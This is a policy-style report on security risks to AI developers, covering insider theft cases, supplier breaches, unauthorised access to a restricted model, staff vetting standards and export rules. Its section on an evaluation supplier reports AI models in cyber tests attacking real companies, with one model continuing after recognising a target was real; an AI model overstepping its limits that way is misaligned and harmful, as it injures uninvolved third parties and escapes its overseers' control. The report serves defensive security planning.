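The risk that Ding would misuse his access also changed much faster than the access itself. He worked on the same kind of systems for years, so a list of engineers with access to chip designs could have stayed accurate for a long time. But he made his first uploads in the same month as the call with Rongshu's chairman, so an assessment of that risk could have gone out of date within weeks.

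### Risk around an employee's departure

An employee who is about to leave has a reason to copy useful work and will soon have less to lose if caught. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project who later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to taking a trade secret. Prosecutors wrote that he had taken it "on his way out the door", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. They also presented evidence that he had downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected server. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

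xAI described a similar sequence in a lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li. In a complaint filed in a California federal court in August 2025, xAI alleged that Li, who had helped to train its Grok models, copied confidential files that July. He had recently accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI said that Li admitted taking files at a meeting on August 14, and that it later found more material he had not disclosed. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. An order of that kind limits possible damage while a case continues and doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

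If xAI's account is right, the company confronted Li within about six weeks of the copying, while Google took 19 months to discover the full extent of what Ding had done. Li's work on Grok would have put him high on a list of staff ranked by breadth of access. His share sale might have moved him higher, since a private company may well know when its staff sell large holdings. But employees also sell shares for reasons such as buying a house, so a developer that treated every large sale as a warning would investigate many people who had no plans to leave.

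Ding's case only partly fits this pattern. His main uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned. If Google had reviewed the last 90 days of his activity when he gave notice, it would have seen the files from December and missed nearly everything else. It would have had to look back 19 months to find his first upload.

He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). Two days after resigning, he tried to open a series of internal documents, and Google's systems blocked his access to some of them. He could still try because his last working day was January 5 and Google did not suspend his account until after the outside tip.

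On the day an employee resigns, a developer could narrow their permissions and review their earlier logs. This takes fairly little effort, since it affects only a few people at once and for only a few weeks. Narrowing permissions does less against someone who plans ahead, because once employees know that giving notice reduces their access, a thief will copy the files before resigning, as Ding mostly did. Reviewing the logs is therefore more valuable, but it works only if the company has kept them for long enough.

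### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. According to The New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and no information about customers or partners had been stolen.

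The newspaper did not report how the hacker got in or what raised the alarm, so outsiders cannot tell whether any particular employee belongs on a priority list. The incident still shows a weakness in ranking people by their permissions. Whoever controls an account that can access only the staff forum can read what researchers from many teams have told each other, which may include algorithmic insights, but a ranking by permissions makes that account look harmless compared with one that can access the model weights.

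Network position describes this risk better, if the developer counts the forum as a link between teams. Extra checks on individual employees would do little, because almost any account with access to the discussions would serve an intruder equally well. OpenAI could split such a forum by project, but researchers would lose some of the casual exchange between teams that makes it useful.

### Thefts that never reach the record

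The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The 2026 court rulings in Ding's case don't change this, because his convictions concern chips and data centres. However, weights could have been stolen without the public finding out. The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only because someone told a newspaper. A developer whose weights were stolen might have similar reasons for keeping quiet, or might not know about the theft.

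Court records cover only thieves who were caught, so they probably exaggerate how careless thieves are. Ding told investors on a slide that his team had developed Google's computing platform, and MiraclePlus, the investment firm that hosted the event, published a summary of his pitch. A more discreet engineer with the same files could have flown to Beijing on January 7 without anyone at Google knowing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other thieves behave in similar ways, but "not quite as blatantly". A developer that designs its alarms around these cases may be preparing for the thieves who are easier to catch.

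Companies and prosecutors also choose which incidents become public. Google referred Ding to the FBI, xAI sued an engineer who was leaving for a competitor, and OpenAI did neither. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, which included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and according to The Wire China, the department wanted to focus on the kind of theft it alleged against Ding. Thefts linked to China are therefore more likely to reach court and the news than thefts for a domestic rival, so the share of insiders with foreign ties is probably higher in public cases than in all cases.

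The other missing group is much larger. Many engineers talk to recruiters, travel to see their families, sell shares and resign, and hardly any of them steal anything. To tell how much a warning sign raises the likelihood of theft, a developer needs two numbers:

strength of a warning sign = share of thieves who show it / share of other staff who show it

Case reports give a rough and probably biased estimate of the first number and no estimate of the second. Suppose that 1,500 of a company's 10,000 employees leave in a year, and that the only three employees who steal secrets are among them. Departing staff are then almost seven times as likely to be thieves as staff in general, but only one in 500 of them is a thief. On these invented numbers, the company would be justified in running a quick automated search of every departing employee's logs, which costs little per person, but not in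 treating all 1,500 as suspects.

A developer could use its own records to find out how often honest staff actually copy files, work from unexpected places or look at documents outside their own projects. It could take a random sample of employees who left over the past few years, including those who raised no alarm, and read their full upload histories. This might also reveal a theft that nobody had noticed.

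## Incidents through suppliers and partners

A developer can search its own logs when it suspects an employee, but a supplier's logs belong to another company. The developer may learn about a breach only when the supplier reports it or when somebody uses what the intruders took.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers.

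In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from systems that installed it. It was online only briefly, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the number of affected organisations at over 2,500. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

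Much less is certain about what the intruders took from Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer either outlet's questions about the group. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, and Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ got the data.

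A data supplier can know things a rival would want without having access to the developer's network. The tasks a developer pays for show which abilities it is trying to improve, and the instructions to the experts show how. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the breach may have exposed such training methods. That would be a loss of algorithmic insights, though no developer has confirmed such a loss.

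Mercor's customers responded to the breach in different ways. Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED. Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and that OpenAI said its users' data was unaffected. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic was also investigating.

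Meta's pause could protect only the data it had not yet sent, because the intruders still had whatever they had copied. The pause also hurt people who had nothing to do with the breach, as some contractors on Meta projects could no longer log hours, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

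On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company limited access to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. A small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model the same day.

Anthropic has confirmed only part of this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The public doesn't know which vendor was involved.

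Bloomberg's sources said that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They said the group then guessed where the model was hosted, using details of Anthropic's earlier practices that had leaked in the Mercor breach. The group reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks but avoided cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the users chose simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

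The evidence doesn't support Tom's Hardware's conclusion that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic. On Bloomberg's account, the group also needed the contractor's permissions, and it might have guessed where Mythos was without the leaked information. But even if the Mercor data only shortened the search, the case shows a problem with scoring suppliers one at a time. Scored separately, Mercor's information and the contractor's account may both have looked harmless, because using the information required an account, and the account's owner wasn't supposed to know where Mythos was.

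Anthropic also had little time to react, because Mercor had confirmed its breach by April 2, five days before the launch. A developer in that position can change whatever the leaked information describes, or have the system check each user's permission for each model, so that someone who knows where a model is still can't use it without permission.

The number of partner companies is a poor guide to the number of access holders. David Lindner, a security executive at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His reasoning is easy to check with invented numbers. If each company gave access to 50 people, there would be 2,000 of them. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing that access within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be:

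1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

Careful vetting of 40 companies would do little about this risk unless it also led them to give access to fewer people.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customer list

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics provider, to record how visitors used the site where programmers manage their accounts for its API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. In November 2025 an attacker entered part of Mixpanel's systems and exported some customer data. Mixpanel said the incident began with a smishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive text messages.

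According to OpenAI's public notice of November 26, the data included API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, and account or organisation IDs. It did not include passwords, API keys, payment details or the content of requests to models.

The Mixpanel breach left thousands of outside access holders more exposed, although it gave the attacker no permissions. A list of the people who manage API accounts is useful to someone who wants to steal their passwords, because a false security warning is more convincing when it is sent to the right address and includes the right account number. OpenAI warned customers to expect such messages. Mixpanel would still have ranked near the bottom of OpenAI's suppliers by breadth of access, since it couldn't open any model or customer account.

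Mixpanel discovered the intrusion by November 9 but did not give OpenAI the affected data until November 25, so for those 16 days OpenAI could not tell customers exactly what the attacker knew about them.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it was expanding its security reviews of other suppliers and raising its requirements for all suppliers and partners. It didn't publish the new requirements, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have reduced the damage without relying on Mixpanel's security by sending it random identifiers instead of names and email addresses. Its product teams would then have needed an extra step to connect the statistics to a particular customer.

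### Irregular and four AI developers

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and find hidden information. In 2026 four developers disclosed that models had left such simulations and entered real companies' systems.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic named Irregular as its partner in all three incidents. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

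The worst damage happened because the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

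The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of them until July 23. That day Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either.

The other disclosures followed over seven weeks. OpenAI said Irregular told it on July 29 about a similar incident, in which an OpenAI model had compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target. In early August, Meta confirmed an incident and said it had learned of it from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI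 labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The number of victims is uncertain because two developers' models may have attacked the same website.

Irregular says all these disclosures concern the same fault. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company traces the fault to a single test scenario and says it was fixed before Anthropic's announcement. According to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), a company spokesperson said that no model had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or carried out "a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic's account supports the claim that no model escaped, since the connection was already open. The claim about sophistication is harder to accept for Mythos 5, which opened an email account and registered with a public software service to publish its package.

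In September Anthropic disclosed a further incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside party's system in January. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model used the same route to the internet as the research model. This suggests that the fault already existed three months before the April incident, but Muncaster does not say whether Irregular ran the January test.

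Constantin argues that the incidents reflect poor supplier management rather than the models' abilities, because they came from one faulty test environment and not from four developers losing control of four models. That is mostly right about the cause but less so about the damage, which also depended on how each model behaved. The supplier's error gave each model the opportunity to attack, but Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real, whereas the research model stopped.

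None of the four developers has reported losing model weights this way. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. If Anthropic had ranked its partners by which internal systems they could access, Irregular would have ranked as a small risk. But Irregular was running unreleased models without their usual safeguards, and the people harmed were outside Anthropic. A developer therefore needs to include harm to third parties in H, the possible harm.

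METR, another evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In one, an attacker used up $600,000 worth of API credits, according to SANS, a US organisation that trains security specialists.

### Several developers with the same supplier

When several developers use the same supplier, a failure at that supplier affects all of them at once. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If four developers use four different suppliers, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 0.02^4, about one in six million. If all four use the same supplier, the chance is 2%.

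Each developer's own risk is 2% in both cases, so a developer that looks only at its own losses has no reason to avoid a supplier its rivals use. Simultaneous failures matter more to regulators and the public, because they can harm many more people and leave no unaffected developer to take over important work. A shared supplier is also a better target, because someone who breaks into Mercor might get information about several developers from a single attack. This probably raises p0, the chance of misuse, above its level at a supplier with one customer.

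Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A supplier with many customers can afford better security staff and can pass on a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different tester with the same fault, Anthropic's discovery would have helped the others only after it became public, and only if they checked for the same fault.

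The public waited longer to learn who was affected. On August 7 Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google confirmed six weeks later that it had been affected. Irregular says it waited to publish its own report until all the customers concerned had commented publicly. A supplier has good reasons to protect its customers' confidentiality, but another developer deciding whether to hire Irregular in August could not have learned from public sources how widespread the problem was.

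Suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. The attack on LiteLLM could affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta through Mercor even if none of the three developers had used LiteLLM. According to the OECD summary, the malicious code entered LiteLLM through another piece of software it relied on. A developer that lists only the firms it has contracts with would miss both LiteLLM and that other software.

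A complete list of suppliers' suppliers would be too long to use, since a modern program can depend on hundreds of open-source packages. The developer could instead ask each important supplier which outside firms and programs can read the developer's data or hold credentials that lead to it. The answers would go out of date whenever the supplier changed its software, so a contract that requires regular updates is more useful than a question on an initial form.

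### Spending as a measure of risk

Companies may be inclined to rank suppliers by spending because they know how much they pay each one. The developers in these cases haven't published their contract values, so the table uses rougher signs of size and importance. It leaves out the vendor in the Mythos case, whose identity is unknown.

| Supplier or partner | Size or apparent importance | What it held or could reach |
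|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Valued at $10 billion | Training data and information about customers' projects |
| LiteLLM | Free open-source library | Credentials on the systems that installed it |
| Mixpanel | Replaceable analytics service | Names, email addresses and account numbers of API customers |
| Irregular | Valued at $450 million in 2025; about 35 to 45 employees | Unreleased models without their usual safeguards |

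A developer that ranked its suppliers by spending would probably have put Mercor high on the list, and rightly, because large contracts often involve many people and a lot of information. But the list would leave out LiteLLM, an open-source library that nobody has to pay for, and would probably rank Mixpanel and Irregular below the firms that provide the developer's offices, electricity and computing power. These cases show that ranking suppliers by spending can miss serious risks completely, but they are few and not a random sample, so they can't show how often the ranking misleads.

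The damage a supplier could cause depends on what it can reach or knows, while payment measures how much work it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer pays a caterer $20 million a year and a model tester $1 million. Each firm has a 2% chance of a serious fault, which would cause 5 units of harm at the caterer and 500 at the tester. The developer can buy a control that halves this chance at either firm for one unit a year. The formula for the value of a control doesn't include the amount paid to each firm, and it gives 0.05 for the caterer and 5 for the tester.

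How much a developer spends with a supplier affects what it can demand. A supplier that earns a large part of its income from one customer will usually accept inspections and extra rules. A supplier with thousands of customers may offer everyone the same standard contract, and the volunteers behind a free software library have no obligations to its users. The developer may therefore have the least influence over some of the suppliers it most needs to control, so it should plan to protect itself with its own controls.

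A better ranking would start with what each supplier can access, including unreleased models, and what it has learned about the developer's methods, systems and customers. What a supplier has learned is harder to establish because no permission list records it. To estimate it, someone from the security team could read everything the developer has sent the supplier over the past year and write down what a rival or an intruder could do with it. This might take days for each supplier, so a developer would have to reserve it for those that handle training data, test models or see customer records.

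### Remedies and their costs

After a breach, a developer's decision to leave a supplier seems to depend at least as much on how easily it can replace the supplier as on how serious the failure was. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel fairly easily because many companies offer web analytics. Testing the cyber abilities of frontier models is much more specialised, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, according to Globes.

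Leaving a supplier can also make a developer less safe for a while. A supplier that has just had a public failure has strong reasons to fix it, while a replacement may have similar undiscovered faults. The old supplier also still holds whatever data it has received, unless the contract requires it to delete the data and the developer can check that it did. A temporary pause gives the developer time to find out what happened, but it can also stop people's income, as it did for Meta's contractors.

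Narrowing a supplier's access is a preventive measure. Mixpanel would have had less personal data. With a data supplier such as Mercor, a developer could divide a project among separate teams, hide its purpose and delete the finished work from the supplier's systems. However, experts may do a task less well if they don't know its purpose, and someone at the developer has to combine the teams' work.

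Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This makes the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers make isolation the default, which seems right for models without their usual safeguards, since a less realistic score does much less harm than an attack on an uninvolved company.

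Audits are more likely to find a lasting fault than a brief one. Testing the internet connection before each of Irregular's exercises, as Anthropic now asks its testers to do, would probably have revealed the opening in minutes. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". For this failure at least, his comment supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that ordinary security practice covers much of what AI developers need.

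A case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, shows the benefit of monitoring. On July 28 the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models. Staff contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. Such monitoring requires someone to be available whenever a test is running, which is expensive for a firm with a few dozen employees. A developer that wants it from a small tester may have to pay for it.

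A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code was online only briefly. It would have worked better for suppliers to wait a few days before installing new versions of open-source software, because other users or security firms will often have found malicious code by then. This also delays security fixes, so suppliers need an exception for urgent ones.

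A certificate from an outside auditor is only as reliable as the auditor. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, reports an allegation that LiteLLM's security credentials were fake, and blames those credentials for the breach. Even if the allegation is true, a false certificate doesn't let an attacker in, though it would explain why customers trusted LiteLLM more than they should have. A developer can send its own staff to test its most sensitive suppliers' systems instead of depending on certificates, but it could hardly do so for hundreds of firms.

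A second supplier keeps work going when the first one fails. With the same invented 2% risk for each supplier and independent failures, the chance that both fail in a year is 0.04%. But if both hold the same secrets, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98^2, or almost 4%, about double the risk with one supplier. A second supplier therefore makes sense for work that must not stop, such as safety tests before a release, but sharing secrets with it is a bad idea. A developer can get some of the benefit without the extra risk by signing a contract with a reserve supplier but sending it nothing until it is needed.

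The calculation also assumes that the two suppliers fail independently. If both data suppliers install LiteLLM automatically, they could lose their credentials at the same time, and the developer would have paid for a second supplier without getting the extra protection. Before signing the second contract, the developer should ask both suppliers which software and outside services they have in common.

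## Graded vetting and the law that limits it

Governments have long matched the depth of a background check to the damage a person could do in the job. An AI developer can do the same, with light checks for most of its staff and thorough ones for the few who could copy model weights. Such a scheme ranks people mainly by how broad their access is. It raises legal problems that narrowing an account's permissions does not, because the developer has to ask about people's private lives and sometimes about their nationality.

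### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements for SL5. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies contributed to the draft, though they didn't necessarily endorse all of it.

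Under the draft, a developer gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the most sensitive models and to infrastructure that security relies on. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the model weights. The developer reviews the levels every year and whenever a position's duties change.

| Level | Checks | Added duties |
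|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same form | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Give notice of travel; acknowledge the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

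The form is a private version of Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire for US government security clearances. Monitoring also increases with the level. At the two lowest levels it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the developer closely monitors how custodians use restricted systems.

The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern. Over three years, an office worker would be rescreened twice and a custodian nearly three times, so the levels differ much more in depth than in frequency. The risk from an employee can change within weeks, as it did with Linwei Ding at Google, so even 13 months is a long gap. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a custodian at a random moment between two screenings, the next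 screening would be six and a half months away on average. Monitoring between screenings would therefore have to catch most such cases.

Most of the rescreening work goes into the people with the least access. A developer with 5,000 staff, 100 at SenL-5 and the rest at SenL-1, would rescreen about 3,360 people a year, only 92 of them custodians. A developer with a limited budget could save a great deal by using a shorter form at SenL-1. It should first check that nobody at that level has an important network position. A help-desk worker who can reset passwords, for example, belongs at a higher level because security relies on the password system.

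The draft adds strict rules for the rooms from which people can reach protected information. Only staff with SenL-5 clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting suppliers, needs a continuous escort. A developer would have to clear enough people at SenL-5 to accompany every technician, which makes it harder to keep that group small. The developer could limit the added risk by giving escorts no accounts on the systems inside.

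Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states, and they list this as an open question. They partly compensate with two-party authorisation. At least one SenL-5 custodian must help approve any operation on the weights, and a dishonest custodian can't carry one out alone.

The draft calls for a list of suppliers ordered by criticality. The entry for each direct supplier describes what it provides, which of the developer's projects or systems use it, and how critical those systems are. The amount the developer pays does not affect the rating. This is better than ranking by spending, but it could still underrate a supplier such as Mixpanel, which held a list of OpenAI's API customers even though its service was not critical. Adding a column for the information each supplier holds would help.

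A list of direct suppliers would also leave out a free library such as LiteLLM if only a supplier used it. The draft addresses this with checks on suppliers' suppliers and contracts that pass the developer's security requirements down the supply chain. Contracts can't bind volunteers who haven't signed them, so for free software the developer has to rely on the checks.

### How experts ranked vetting

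*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends that governments help AI developers vet staff in their most sensitive roles. According to its chapter on vetting, ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Investigators for a government clearance also examine finances, foreign travel and contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They may use a polygraph, and an applicant who lies to them can lose the job and face legal penalties.

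The chapter gives two examples that call for different controls. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs at US companies, and a careful identity check at hiring could stop many of them. The chapter also cites Ding, whom it describes as having stolen secrets for the benefit of China, though a judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions. A check at hiring would have come too early to catch his contacts with a recruiter, so his case supports the chapter's advice to repeat checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly.

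Vetting was one of 68 proposals that the researchers compared. They began with five interviews, after inviting 30 people, and drew up a preliminary list. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, added ideas and rated the importance of each proposal. Seven others estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. They combined the results as follows:

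cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The last term divides the credit among everyone working on a proposal. If one project already exists, a second gets half the score it would get alone.

Vetting came eleventh for cost-effectiveness, though the published list puts it tenth. The researchers added it after merging three similar proposals, and the list leaves out a higher-scoring proposal on security audits that is also among the ten most important. Vetting did not reach the top ten for importance, where it scored 24.2 and the tenth-placed proposal scored 35.2. At least 14 proposals scored higher than vetting for importance.

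These rankings depend on very few opinions. The researchers converted the experts' ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 experts rated vetting, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised its average by about 6.4 points, enough to move it from eleventh to seventh for cost-effectiveness. The experts also disagreed more about vetting than about the average proposal.

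Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, the firm whose test environment was involved in the incidents at four AI developers. Two of them co-founded the firm and own shares in it. Another author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. They declared these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for any influence on the method or recommendations. Irregular could profit from the proposals on audits and simulated attacks, which match services it sells. Its declared services don't include background checks, so the conflict matters less for the chapter on vetting.

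At least three of the paper's authors also contributed to the SL5 Standard, so the two documents are not independent evidence for strict vetting. Neither includes a test of whether vetting reduces theft.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when hardly anyone is malicious. Suppose that 5 of a developer's 5,000 staff are malicious, and that a check catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones:

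true alarms = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 250

Fewer than 2% of the people flagged are malicious. A developer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 250 honest employees to remove four or five malicious ones.

Still, only about one in 9,500 employees who pass the check is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 employees overall. That is a good reason to require a pass before giving someone access to the weights, but a failure does not prove that an employee is malicious.

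A developer could limit the check to the 100 people with the broadest access. The table shows two possible results, given as long-run averages.

| Group checked | Malicious people | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4.5 | 250 | 1.8% |
| 100 staff, same rate of malice | 0.1 | 0.09 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 100 staff, ten times the rate | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |

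Checking 100 people instead of 5,000 cuts the false alarms from 250 to five. But each alarm is more likely to be correct only if malicious people are more common in the smaller group. They may be, because foreign intelligence services look for people with valuable access. However, a trusted group of long-serving employees could contain a smaller share of malicious people than the rest of the company, and developers have too few known cases to tell which is true.

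A stronger reason to limit the check is H, the harm a person could do. A false alarm about a recruiter takes investigators about as much time as one about a custodian, but a true alarm about the custodian prevents a much larger loss. The developer accepts that it will miss malicious people outside the group. In the middle row it leaves 4.9 of the five unexamined, so it also has to restrict what people outside the group can reach.

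A second check on the people flagged by the first would help if the two made their mistakes independently. With the same error rates, it would reduce the 250 false alarms to about 12 and keep about four of the true ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. But a questionnaire and an interview may both flag someone just because their parents live abroad. The second check then repeats the first one's mistake and gives the developer unwarranted confidence.

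Real error rates are probably worse than these invented ones. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes personnel security as an immature discipline, with only limited evidence for many established practices. Martin is an insider who has written a book on the subject. A developer should therefore respond to an alarm with steps that do little damage if the person is innocent, such as a conversation or a temporary second approval for sensitive work.

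### The order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied both abroad and inside the United States, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its foreign employees also lost access. The company said the order explicitly covered them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

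The government partly reversed the order on June 26 by letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as running and defending critical infrastructure. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

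In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic would introduce new software to block harmful cyber requests and give the government access to models before release.

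None of these reported terms concerns employee vetting. Foreign staff lost access on June 12 and could regain it after June 30, apparently without new individual checks. This suggests that officials worried mainly about misuse of the models' cyber abilities, and that a rule written for a wider purpose also covered the employees.

The order applied regardless of an employee's breadth of access, network position or exposure. A foreign researcher who could only send questions to Fable 5 came under the same rule as a foreign engineer who could copy its weights. The order also took effect immediately, whereas a developer would need weeks or months to vet its foreign staff.

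The withdrawal covered only the two models, so the government could issue a similar order about another model or another company. Just Security cites a report by The Information, a news outlet, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models. The industry objected, and the idea did not appear in an executive order that June. A developer can prepare by setting access permissions separately for each model and keeping an accurate record of which employees the export rules would affect. It could then revoke some people's access to one model without stopping everyone's work.

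Governments may also influence a developer's choice of partners. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials "picking the customers". A developer's own ranking of partners matters less if the government decides who gets access, but the developer still has to decide how closely to monitor each partner with access.

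### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The June order used the decades-old principle of deemed exports. Under US export rules, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country of nationality. Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have long had to manage deemed exports.

AI models complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information on request. An engineer at an aerospace firm has to open a file to see a controlled design, so the firm can log who opens it. But a researcher testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical weapons may receive controlled information in an answer no one has seen before. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. These logs would also show attempts to extract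 algorithmic insights, but developers would have to protect them carefully because they would contain much of the company's most sensitive work.

Companies manage deemed exports with technology control plans, which set out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A plan lets most staff work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

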